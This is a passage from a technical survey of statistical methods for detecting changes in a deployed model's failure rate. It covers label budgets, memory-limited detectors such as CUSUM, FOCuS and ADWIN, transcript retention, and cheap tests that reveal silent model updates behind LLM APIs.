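The theorem assumes that outputs are independent, with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. The label rate must shrink in proportion to 1/ln(A) as false alarms become rarer. The monitor must keep to its label budget over one sufficiently long stretch of safe data, and the limit on false alarms must hold over an initial period.

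Cao uses a deliberately absurd monitor to show that a long average time between false alarms is not enough. The monitor makes one random choice at the start. With probability 1 − b, it raises an alarm on the first output. With probability b, it labels every output from then on and uses a higher alarm threshold. Its average label rate is b and its average time to a false alarm is at least A, yet it avoids the 1/b wait.

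The bound is not very informative for rare failures. In the example service, 1/b is 1,000 outputs, or less than a minute and a half of traffic. With one false alarm a year, A is 365 million, and detecting a doubling of the tolerated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 requires ln(A)/h, or about 510,000 outputs. One of the bound's smaller terms, 3 ln(ln A)/h, is about 230,000 outputs, which is far larger than 1/b.

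Real monitors can take much longer to detect a change than the bound requires. The data-efficient CUSUM in the example takes 25 days to detect a doubling of the failure rate. Almost all of that time is spent in light checking, because the monitor has to find a failure before it starts checking every output. Finding one takes 13 days on average at the doubled rate, and nearly half of the resulting bursts of full checking end without an alarm. It is an open question whether any schedule based on past labels can reach the bound.

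### Using inputs as a trigger

A monitor can use changes in the model's inputs, which it receives for free, to decide when to start buying labels. Earlier systems used this idea. *Request-and-reverify* (2018), for instance, screened unlabelled data for signs of drift and then bought labels to confirm it.

Cao analyses a version that divides the inputs into blocks. If the average input in one block is unusually far from normal, the monitor labels every output in the next block. The operator sets the threshold so that only a share b of blocks trigger labelling while the inputs are normal. Only the labels count towards an alarm, through an e-detector that accumulates evidence that the failure rate exceeds τ.

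If a harmful change also shifts the inputs, this monitor's worst-case delay is about ln(A)/h, without the 1/b. The proof covers normally distributed inputs whose mean moves by a fixed amount, but not weak or gradual shifts. If the input distribution stays the same, watching the inputs cannot help, and the bound with 1/b applies to every monitor.

Cao tested the rule on US census records from 2018. A model that predicts income, trained on Californian data, had an error rate of 17.1% on other Californian records. Inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from the Californian data by similar amounts, but the model's error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. The tolerated rate was 20.1%, so a monitor should raise an alarm only for South Dakota.

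In each simulated run, the records switched from California to another state. The table gives the average number of South Dakota records before the alarm. The middle column shows the fastest of three rules that resemble data-efficient CUSUM, chosen after the results were known. Runs stopped after 200,000 records even if there had been no alarm, so the averages for random checks are too low wherever this happened.

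| Share labelled before the change | Random checks | Best rule using past labels | Input trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82,920 | 3,972 | 1,156 |
| 0.5% | over 155,000 | 7,010 | 1,225 |
| 0.2% | over 195,000 | 16,255 | 1,293 |

A monitor that labelled every record took 878 records to detect the shift. The input trigger took close to that at every budget, while the best rule using past labels became slower as the budget shrank. That rule's delay beyond 878 records was about 31/b at all three budgets, so the extra delay was inversely proportional to the budget, as predicted, but the constant was far larger than the theoretical minimum. Moves to West Virginia and Montana gave similar ratios, as did moving a second model, which predicted travel times, from California to Nebraska, Kansas and North Dakota.

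The input trigger failed when the model became worse on unchanged inputs. To simulate this, Cao kept the Californian records and reversed 15% of the verdicts at random, which raised the error rate to 27%. A hybrid monitor split its budget equally between the input trigger and a rule based on past labels. The table shows average delays and, in parentheses, how many of 500 runs ended without an alarm.

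| Share labelled before the change | Past labels only | Input trigger only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,906 (0) | 136,060 (153) | 9,614 (0) |
| 0.5% | 8,417 (0) | 171,413 (316) | 17,597 (0) |
| 0.2% | 18,957 (0) | 193,622 (458) | 41,934 (4) |

With the travel-time model and a budget of 0.2%, the trigger alone missed the change in all 500 runs, while the hybrid missed it in 49. The hybrid detected the harmful moves between states almost as fast as the trigger alone. The second channel is therefore a good safeguard, although splitting the budget roughly doubles the delay when inputs don't change.

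The opposite problem arose in DC, where the inputs changed but the model improved. The trigger stayed on, and the monitor labelled more than 99.7% of all records at every budget. The travel-time monitor labelled 99.98% after a harmless move to Alaska. Neither monitor exceeded its budget, because the budget applies only to safe data from before a change.

Cao reduced labelling in DC by letting the monitor treat the new inputs as normal once its labels gave enough evidence that the error rate was below the tolerated level. The monitor then labelled about 2% of records over the whole period after the move, raised no false alarms in 500 runs, and was no slower to detect the harmful moves. One weakness of this version is that evidence of safety from before a later harmful change can count towards accepting the new inputs.

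### The cost after the trigger

In the example service, a harmless change in traffic could cause an input trigger to request up to a million labels a day, so the operator would have to cap the number. A cap lengthens the detection delay but doesn't cause false alarms, because an unlabelled output leaves the betting capital unchanged.

Detecting a harmful change also takes many labels. To detect a doubling, the monitor needs labels for about 510,000 outputs, which arrive in half a day but would take 510 days to label at the usual rate. Even with the lower CUSUM threshold from the previous section, it would need about 200,000 labels.

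The census models needed far fewer labels because their failures were common. In South Dakota, one label provided over 400 times as much evidence as one label does about the doubling in the example service. When failures are rare, a trigger can start intensive checking sooner, but it cannot reduce the number of random labels needed to confirm the harm.

Knowing which inputs are risky can reduce that number. In the flu epidemic example, all serious failures come from dose questions, whose share of traffic rises from 1% to 2%. An input monitor would detect this rise after about 5,000 outputs, or seven minutes. The operator could then label only the answers to dose questions. Half a day's traffic contains about 10,000 of these, and labelling them gives the same evidence as labelling all 510,000 outputs.

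According to Cao, labelling only some kinds of input can prove that the overall failure rate is too high only if the failures among those inputs are enough by themselves to exceed the tolerated rate. The flu example meets this condition. If an update had instead caused failures in legal questions, the same 10,000 labels would have missed them.

### Detectors with few or no labels

Methods that use very few or no labels depend on assumptions about what a harmful change will look like, and they miss changes that don't fit those assumptions.

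*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tests only whether the inputs have changed. It splits the training data, a reference sample and the new data into matching batches. For each set of batches, it measures the distance from the training batch to the reference batch and to the new batch. A paired t-test then checks whether the two distances differ on average. The method assumes that the batches are independent and numerous enough for the average difference to be roughly normally distributed.

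Batching reduces the computation the test needs. One common distance measure compares every pair of data points, so comparing two samples of 5,000 points takes about 25 million comparisons between them, and the usual test repeats the calculation on many random reshufflings of the data. With 50 batches of 100 points, the test needs 500,000 comparisons and no reshuffling.

The test treats harmful and benign shifts alike, so an operator who used it on the census model could not tell DC from South Dakota. Running it daily also brings back the problem of repeated looks, since at a 5% error rate it would raise a false alarm about once every 20 days. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a method without labels cannot detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and correct answers.

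**Predicted errors.** Amoukou and colleagues (2024) try to detect harmful shifts specifically. Their method has a second model estimate the monitored model's errors, and it needs no labels after deployment. It works only as long as those estimates remain informative when conditions change. The census study shows how that can fail. Cao trained a simple error predictor, different from the one used by Amoukou and colleagues, on Californian data and compared its predictions with the true error rates:

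| Place | True error rate | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| California | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| Washington, DC | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| South Dakota | 27.8% | 18.6% |
| West Virginia | 28.0% | 17.8% |
| Montana | 25.4% | 18.7% |

All the predictions are below the tolerated 20.1%, so an alarm that relied on them would have missed all three harmful moves, even though the inputs had clearly changed. Cao used the predictor as only one of several signals for the trigger, so the predictor's errors did not prevent detection.

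MLDemon, by Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), combines signals from the inputs with labels that it requests from experts. It is designed to balance the cost of labels against errors in the estimated accuracy, and its analysis assumes gradual drift. A sudden model update that leaves the inputs unchanged breaks that assumption. MLDemon, like any other monitor, could then detect the harm only through its next labels.

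WATCH, by Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), tests whether new data still fit the pattern of earlier data. It accumulates evidence from how unusual each new observation is, and reweights the earlier data to allow for mild shifts in the inputs. This avoids many alarms about benign shifts, but it can also miss mild shifts that are harmful. If the share of dose questions doubles and the model answers each kind of question as well as before, reweighting can account for the entire change even though serious failures double. WATCH also needs labels to detect a change in how inputs relate to right answers.

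A monitor can check a language model's outputs as well as its inputs without paying for labels. This helps detect some model updates, such as those that make answers shorter or refusals more common. The table shows where three causes of a doubled failure rate would appear in the example service.

| Cause | Change in inputs | Change in outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dose questions double | 10,000 more a day | 10,000 more answers about doses |
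| An update doubles the share of wrong doses | none | about 100 more wrong doses a day |
| A regulator lowers the maximum dose | none | none |

A monitor that compares averages over all traffic would almost certainly miss 100 changed answers in a million. A grader that checks doses might catch them. In the last case, the grader would also fail if it still applied the old maximum dose.

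## How much memory a monitor needs

A monitor can track a failure rate without storing the outputs it has checked. CUSUM, for example, keeps a running total instead. To find out how little memory a monitor needs, theorists model it as a machine with S memory states. After each check, the machine's next state depends only on its current state, the verdict and perhaps a random number. Storing the state takes log2(S) bits, so a machine with 16 states needs 4 bits.

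*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) surveys what machines with a fixed number of states can do when the rules for moving between states stay the same over time. Thomas Cover showed in 1969 that if the rules may change with the number of checks, four states are enough to tell two rates apart with an error that shrinks to zero. But the machine must also count the checks, and the memory needed for that count grows without limit.

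### Telling two failure rates apart

Suppose the failure rate is either p or a higher rate q, and the machine must decide which. Martin Hellman and Cover proved in 1970 that, however many outputs the machine checks, its long-run probability of error in the worse of the two cases is at least

1 / (g^((S−1)/2) + 1)

where g is the odds of a failure at the higher rate divided by the odds at the lower rate:

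g = q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

The proof compares the share of time the machine spends in each state at rates p and q. For each state, ρ is the share at rate q divided by the share at rate p. If the states are sorted by increasing ρ and a line is drawn between two neighbours, then in the long run the machine must cross the line upwards as often as downwards at either rate. Changing the rate from p to q multiplies the probability of any move by at most q/p and at least (1 − q)/(1 − p). The crossings can therefore balance only if ρ just above the line is at most g times ρ just below it. With S states there are S − 1 such lines, so the largest ρ is at most g^(S−1) times the smallest.

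Now let a be the error when the rate is p and b the error when it is q. The machine gives each answer in some set of states, and the limits on ρ in those states imply

ab ≥ (1 − a)(1 − b) / g^(S−1)

Setting a equal to b gives the Hellman–Cover limit.

For rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, g is almost exactly 2. A machine with one bit of memory has an error of at least 41%, and one with three bits has an error of at least 8%. With 15 states, which fit in four bits, the error is at least 1/129, or about 0.8%.

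Getting close to that limit takes a very long time. One suitable machine moves up a state after every failure and moves down a state after a good output with a probability of about 1 in 7,100. It tends to drift to the top at the higher failure rate and to the bottom at the lower one. Hellman and Cover improved the design by making the two end states hard to leave, so the machine spends most of its time where its answer is most reliable. The table gives calculated results for 15 states and 1,000 checks a day. The wait is the average time the machine takes to move from the bottom state to the top after the failure rate doubles.

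| Share of exits from end states that the machine allows | Long-run error | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.0% | 198 days |
| 1 in 10 | 2.5% | 351 days |
| 1 in 200 | 0.9% | 9.8 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 47 years |

Adding a few more bits of memory removes most of this wait. With 17 bits, a monitor can store the running total of evidence to the nearest 0.0001 and decide when the total reaches +4.6 or −4.6. It takes four to five months on average and is wrong about 1% of the time.

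The limit also assumes that the monitor can generate random numbers without using any of its memory. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2020) studies machines that have no random numbers. One of its designs waits for a long run of identical verdicts, which is rare but strong evidence. For the two rates in the example, this design could decide on the higher rate after three failures in a row and on the lower rate after about 108,000 good outputs in a row. Counting to 108,000 takes 17 bits, and at 1,000 checks a day, three consecutive failures would take about 340,000 years to appear.

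### Estimating a single rate

F. J. Samaniego described a machine in 1973 that estimates a rate instead of choosing between two. It behaves as if it kept the last S − 1 verdicts, but stores only i, the number of failures among them. A real window would drop its oldest verdict whenever a new one arrived. This machine doesn't know what the oldest verdict was, so it drops one at random, which is a failure with probability i/(S − 1). The rules are therefore:

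- After a failure, i rises by 1 with probability 1 − i/(S − 1) and otherwise stays the same.
- After a good output, i falls by 1 with probability i/(S − 1) and otherwise stays the same.

The estimate is i/(S − 1). In the long run, i has the same distribution as the number of failures in a real sample of S − 1 outputs, so the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) / (S − 1)

A monitor design known as the imaginary sliding window needs about a million states, or 20 bits of memory, to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a typical error of 10% of that rate.

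Tom Leighton and Ronald Rivest proved in 1986 that no machine can do fundamentally better at every rate. Any machine with S states has an expected squared error of at least a constant divided by S at some rate p. They showed that the long-run probability of each state is a ratio of two polynomials in p, of degree S − 1 and with no negative coefficients. Such a ratio cannot change sharply enough with p to allow a smaller error.

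In *Deterministic Finite-Memory Bias Estimation*, Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2022) proved that a machine with S states can reach an error of order 1/S without random numbers. This disproved Leighton and Rivest's conjecture that the error of such a machine would have an additional factor of log S. Their machine divides its states into about √S blocks. Each block uses runs of identical verdicts to test whether the rate is above or below a particular value, then passes control to the next block up or down.

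The Leighton–Rivest result concerns the worst-case rate, so an operator who cares only about rare failures can use less memory. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the million-state machine stays near i = 100 and almost never goes above 200. If the operator doesn't need to measure rates above 1 in 1,000, the machine can stop counting at i = 1,000. It then has 1,001 states, which fit in 10 bits.

In either version, the supply of labels limits the monitor far more than memory does. The imaginary window takes about a million checks to reflect 63% of a change, which is 1,000 days in the example service. Exponential weighting with the same lag has half the variance because it doesn't drop verdicts at random. It has to store its estimate more precisely, but even an ordinary 64-bit number takes very little memory.

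### Searching for a change of unknown time and size

A monitor needs more memory when the operator can't specify in advance what change to detect. CUSUM needs to store only one number because the operator has fixed the rate to detect. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test considers every past moment at which the change could have begun and every possible new rate. Wang and Xie (2022) point out in *Sequential change-point detection* that the GLR test's memory and computation per observation generally grow at least in proportion to the length of the record.

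With human labels, the example service could still run a full search. A rise in the failure rate always fits best if it begins at a failure, so the search only needs to consider failures as starting points, and the checkers find only about 37 a year. A grader that reads every output raises about 10,000 flags a day, so after a year the search would have to reconsider 3.7 million possible starting points after each of a million daily verdicts.

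The FOCuS family of algorithms gets the same answer as the full search because it discards only starting points that can never explain the record better than the others. It deletes a candidate time if the flag rate since then is no higher than it was between the previous candidate and that time. In that case, a change that began either at the previous candidate or just now would explain the record at least as well, whatever the new rate. Later verdicts cannot reverse this, because they add the same evidence to every existing candidate. For each remaining candidate, FOCuS stores two whole numbers, the counts of outputs and flags since the previous candidate.

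*A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Ward, Romano and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same deletions are valid for yes-or-no data, counts and several other kinds of measurement. On average, about log T candidates remain after T observations. The method also works when the normal rate is unknown, which removes one of CUSUM's main weaknesses.

Ward and colleagues also reduced the computation. For each candidate, the algorithm stores an upper limit on the evidence that all older candidates could add, so it can usually stop after examining the newest. In their simulations, this cut the number of candidates examined per observation from about 7.4 to about 1 when no change had occurred. On 50 yes-or-no sequences of a million values each, the number of arithmetic operations stayed at around 15 per value.

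An approximate search can handle a wider range of tests. Moen (2025), in *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection*, stores running totals at past points that are spaced further apart the further back they go. The method divides the past into intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps at most two totals for each. If at least half the record predates the change, one stored point is always at least half as far back as the change and no further back than it. In tests that compare averages, the mismatch between that point and the change can shrink the measured difference between before and after by up to a third. In Moen's simulations, the method lost a moderate amount of power, most visibly for weak changes.

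Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced ADWIN (adaptive windowing) in 2007. It detects changes in a rate and also estimates the current rate, by averaging over a window that grows while the rate seems stable. After new verdicts arrive, ADWIN splits the window into an older and a newer part at many points. If the averages of the two parts differ at any of these points by more than chance would explain, it drops the oldest data.

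To save memory, ADWIN stores the window as a series of buckets, each of which records only how many verdicts it covers and how many were flags. Each new verdict starts in a bucket of size 1. When the number of buckets of one size exceeds a set limit, often five, ADWIN merges the two oldest into one of twice the size. It therefore keeps less detail about older verdicts, and it can split the window only between buckets.

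This generality makes detection slower. Suppose failures double from 100 to 200 a day after a normal year, and the grader's error rates stay fixed. With a common default setting, ADWIN would reach its threshold after about 27 days of the grader's verdicts. CUSUM designed for exactly this change, with one false alarm a year, would take about 10 days. The comparison is rough because ADWIN's setting does not translate directly into a false-alarm interval.

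Window-limited CUSUM, by Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, keeps CUSUM's running total but estimates the new rate from the last w verdicts. The estimate excludes the verdict that the monitor is about to score, so the usual threshold still guarantees the false-alarm interval. The operator must restrict the estimate to rates above the normal one. For a single unknown rate, the best window length is approximately

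w = √(ln(γ)/2) / KL

where γ is the required false-alarm interval and KL is the average evidence per verdict after the change. A GLR test restricted to a window needs at least ln(γ)/KL verdicts, because it uses the same window to estimate the new rate and to gather evidence of the change. For the grader's verdicts in the example, that comes to about 50 days of data, compared with 8 days for window-limited CUSUM.

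Estimation error reduces the average evidence by about 1/(2w) per verdict, or 16% in this case. The guaranteed delay also includes a full window at the start. Xie and colleagues suggest avoiding this wait by running every window length up to a maximum in parallel, which requires a higher threshold.

The table compares the storage that these methods would need after a year of the grader's verdicts.

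| Method | What it stores | Work per verdict | Detection power lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 3.7 million flag times | up to millions of comparisons | none |
| FOCuS | about 20 candidates | about 15 operations in simulations | none |
| Moen's grid | fewer than 60 running totals | one test per total | up to a third of the difference in averages |
| ADWIN | about 130 buckets | up to one test per bucket | a stricter threshold and coarse splits |
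| Window-limited CUSUM | 7.9 million verdicts and one total | a few operations | about 16% of the evidence |

Even the longest record in the table takes only a few megabytes. Saving memory matters when an operator runs thousands of these searches at once or uses small devices. FOCuS is the obvious choice for monitoring a single failure rate because it stores the least and loses nothing.

Some systems set a fixed memory limit. *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) adapts a Bayesian detector to store a set number of possible changepoints and discard the least probable one whenever a new one arrives. The detector's accuracy was stable with as few as ten stored, although it has no guarantee like that of FOCuS.

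### Thousands of categories

Monitoring a fixed list of categories takes little memory. Ten failure types, 50 languages and 1,000 customer groups make 500,000 separate rates, and storing a four-byte CUSUM total for each would take 2 megabytes. The number of labels is a much tighter limit. With 1,000 checks a day spread over 50,000 combinations of language and customer group, each combination gets one label every 50 days.

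Searching for a joint change in many rates takes more memory. Moen describes MdFOCuS, an extension of FOCuS whose expected number of candidates grows as (log t)^p, where p is the number of quantities and t is the length of the record. For five quantities and a million outputs, that is on the order of half a million candidates, so MdFOCuS's designers use an approximation for five or more quantities.

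Exact counting also takes a lot of memory when nobody can list the categories in advance. Suppose an operator wants to know which three-word phrases have become more common in the model's answers. At 500 words per answer, the example service produces about 500 million phrases a day, many of them unique.

A count sketch, which Moses Charikar, Kevin Chen and Martin Farach-Colton published in 2002, replaces the list of phrases with a small table of counters. In each row of the table, a fixed formula assigns every phrase a counter and a sign, plus or minus. Each time a phrase appears, the monitor adds 1 to its counter in the rows where its sign is plus and subtracts 1 in the rows where it is minus. To estimate a phrase's count, the monitor reads its counter in each row, flips the value if the sign is minus, and takes the median. Many phrases share each counter, but their contributions tend to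 cancel out because their signs differ.

Sketches suit drift detection because the operator can subtract yesterday's table from today's. Phrases whose counts did not change then disappear from the result. The standard error of the difference in one row is

√(sum of squared changes in all phrases / number of counters in the row)

A sketch with five rows of a million counters takes 20 megabytes and needs five updates per phrase. If phrase counts vary only by chance from day to day, the error is about 32 occurrences per row and about 17 after taking the median, so a phrase that appeared 100 more times than yesterday would stand out. It would still stand out if a news event changed the counts of 100 common phrases by 10,000 each, because the chance that it shares a counter with one of them is only about 1 in 10,000 in any one row, and a single bad row barely affects the median. But if a model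 update changed the counts of 10 million phrases by 30 each, the error after taking the median would rise to about 54, and the increase of 100 would be hard to distinguish from noise. The sketch also cannot list the phrases that changed, so the operator has to keep a separate list of candidates to look up.

A monitor can answer some questions without counting categories. For example, to find out whether a model's answers are becoming more repetitive, it can record how often consecutive answers fall into the same category. Berg and colleagues point out that this requires storing only the previous category and an estimate of a single rate, which the imaginary sliding window can provide.

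Using less memory can increase the number of labels a monitor needs to learn which features of an input predict failures. Berg and colleagues describe an algorithm by Jacob Steinhardt and John Duchi that uses a count sketch for a version of this problem where only a few of many features matter. Halving the sketch's memory roughly doubles the number of observations required by the algorithm's performance guarantee. An operator should rarely accept that trade, since a label costs far more than a few kilobytes of memory.

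In extreme cases, a shortage of memory makes learning practically impossible. Ran Raz studied a problem in which the answer depends on whether the number of features present from a hidden set is odd or even. With 1,000 possible features, about a million bits of memory and little more than 1,000 examples are enough to find the hidden set. Raz proved that any method with less than 40,000 bits (5 kilobytes) of memory needs at least 2^40 examples, about a trillion. Real failures seldom follow such a rule, but the result shows that a monitor cannot always compensate for lost records by waiting for more data.

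### What deleting transcripts makes impossible

Each compact record above is designed for a question that the operator chose in advance. A failure count, for example, is enough to estimate how often one grader finds one kind of failure, but it can't show what a different grader would have found. Some statistical comparisons also need the original data. Moen's examples are tests that rank all observations, reshuffle them at random or measure the distance between every pair.

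Full transcripts take much more space than counts. If an input and its output average 5 kilobytes, the example service produces 5 gigabytes a day, or 1.8 terabytes a year. Most companies can afford to store that much, so privacy rules and contracts are often a stronger reason than storage costs to delete transcripts. Long transcripts from AI agents can take far more space.

An operator who keeps old transcripts can run the old and new versions of a grader on the same outputs to tell whether the grader or the model has changed. Suppose an update makes the grader flag an additional 0.1% of outputs. With 3,000 retained transcripts, there is a 95% chance of finding at least one on which the two versions disagree. With 30,000, the operator would expect about 30 disagreements, enough for a reasonable estimate of the effect. Once the old transcripts are gone, the operator can still compare the two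 versions on new transcripts, but can't find out how the new version would have judged the old model.

The operator also can no longer apply a new standard to past answers. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug, for example, the operator would need the old answers to count how many would have failed under the new rule.

The same problem arises when someone discovers a kind of failure that nobody had thought to count. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for break-ins only because it still had them. Suppose the operator of the example service discovers a new failure six months after it began, and it affects 1 in 10,000 outputs. With complete transcripts and an accurate test for the failure, the operator could date its start to within about 15 minutes, because 100 cases occur every day. The old grader's failure counts might not reflect it at all.

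A random sample preserves part of this ability with a small fraction of the storage. Keeping 1,000 random transcripts a day takes about 1.8 gigabytes a year. Over six months, the sample would contain about 18 cases of the new failure, and the first would typically appear about ten days after the start. These cases would show roughly when the problem began and how common it was, but not which users it affected.

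Besides a random sample, the operator can keep every output that the grader flagged, as long as they record each transcript's probability of selection to weight the results later. The random sample is still needed to catch kinds of failure that the grader misses.

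## Detecting changes in a model reached only through an API

Many people who depend on a language model can reach it only through an API. They include companies that build products on another firm's model, researchers who want to repeat an experiment, and regulators checking that a provider still serves the model they approved. They can still check whether the model has changed by sending it the same prompts at different times and comparing the responses.

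When the prompts are fixed, a change in traffic cannot explain a difference in outputs. The difference must come from chance or from a change in the model or the system that serves it. The tests below look for such changes at an endpoint, meaning one model as served by one provider.

Most of these tests need no human labels, but every query costs money. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

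### Log Probability Tracking

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made monitoring about a thousand times cheaper by requesting only one token (a word or piece of a word) of output. For each position in its response, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Some APIs also return the log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of these probabilities) of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

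Log-probabilities provide far more information than the chosen token. Suppose an update raises one token's probability from 50% to 51%. An observer who sees only the chosen tokens would need about 39,000 responses from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% false-positive rate. The same update raises the token's log-probability by about 0.02. If that value normally varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 16 responses from each period are enough.

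The test has four steps:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" ten times in each period and request one token each time.
2. Average each token's log-probability within each period. If a token is missing from a response's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
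4. Shuffle the 20 responses into two random groups of ten, many times, and repeat the calculation. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.

The shuffling is necessary because even an unchanged model returns slightly different log-probabilities each time. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are. The batch size can affect the order in which a chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. Successive requests may also go to different chips. Over two weeks, the log-probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fluctuated around stable averages.

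To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them, adding random noise to their weights or removing some of the weights. They compared their test with two others. Model Equality Testing (MET) compares 50-token responses to 25 prompts, and the other test compares accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The AUC in the table is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

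| Test | AUC | Input / output tokens per comparison | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | 0.915 | 28 / 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 / 9,900 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | 29,000 / 20,000 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for Log Probability Tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearest advantage of Log Probability Tracking is its lower cost. The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one response per prompt per hour. At that rate, collecting ten new responses to a prompt takes ten hours.

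The test reliably detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It also detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. The algebra questions reached comparable accuracy only when about 6% of the weights were removed, and MET only when half were removed. All three tests had difficulty detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. In one of the models, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

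Live monitoring needs a stricter alarm rule because an hourly test with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year on every endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues compared adjacent windows of 24 hourly responses and flagged a change only if the average difference in log-probability was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A difference of 1 means a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule would almost certainly miss the smallest changes in the benchmark.

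Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints in a little over four months, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because anyone can download the original weights.

There is no independent record to check these detections against. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

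The method also requires the provider to return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned log-probabilities.

### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method for endpoints that return only text. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are nearly tied.

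Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, explains why such prompts are so sensitive. The model first gives each token a score. If two tokens are far ahead of all others and the first leads the second by Δ, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

where T is the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more a small lead matters. Suppose an update increases the first token's lead by just 0.01. The table shows how p changes for a prompt on which the tokens were tied and for one on which the first token led by 1.

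| Temperature | Tied prompt | Prompt with a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 50.2% | 73.1% to 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% to 52.5% | 99.995% to 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 73.1% | about 100% before and after |
| 0.001 | 50% to 99.995% | about 100% before and after |

The evidence one response gives about a small change in Δ is proportional to p(1 − p)/T². When the two tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is always 1/4, so the evidence grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/T² grows, so the evidence approaches zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for any number of tokens and almost any small change to the weights.

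At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token. Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, and small numerical errors can then change which of the nearly tied tokens the model chooses. If the same prompt produces different first tokens at this setting, the top tokens are probably nearly tied.

To find prompts for which two first tokens are about equally likely, the monitor sends thousands of very short prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. If two tokens are exactly tied, three requests have a 3/4 chance of producing both, compared with 1/2 for two requests. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that three requests per prompt is the cheapest choice unless more than three-quarters of the prompts have such a tie.

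The monitor then sends five near-tie prompts 50 times each to record how often each token appears. At each later check, it sends each prompt three times and measures how far the token shares have moved. The distance for one prompt is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. It equals 0.5 if a prompt that was evenly split between two tokens now always produces one of them.

This can also happen by chance when the model has not changed. If two tokens are equally likely, three responses to the same prompt will all match a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five prompts in about one of every 1,000 checks, if the responses are independent. A monitor that checked hourly and raised an alarm whenever the average distance reached 0.5 would therefore raise about nine false alarms a year.

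On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. MET at temperature zero reached only 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67 a year. B3IT's AUC for a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. B3IT sends 15 requests an hour, while Log Probability Tracking sends one and costs $0.14 a year, so the cost per request is about the same.

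Chauvin and colleagues found at least one near-tie prompt on 102 of 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints, or 78%. The search failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which contains the first token the model generates. Other reasoning models showed their reasoning but produced output only after many extra tokens, which made each query more expensive.

In a separate test, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirms that one of the changes occurred when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Monitoring these endpoints hourly would cost an average of $0.52 each per year.

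Eight changes in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate that Log Probability Tracking found. The two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the higher rate does not show that B3IT catches more changes.

Near-tie prompts are specific to a model. If a prompt was a near-tie on one endpoint, its odds of being a near-tie on another were 2.4 times those of other prompts when both endpoints served the same model, but only 1.07 times when they served different models. The monitor therefore has to search for them again after a large change, but the initial search and reference samples cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

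### Comparing providers with the same prompts

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which avoids this search by using the same prompts for every endpoint. It also uses only the first token of each response, but it makes 800 requests for each snapshot, or fingerprint, of the endpoint.

The monitor turns each first token into a vector, a list of numbers that gives it a position in space. It then compares two fingerprints by their energy distance. For each prompt, this is

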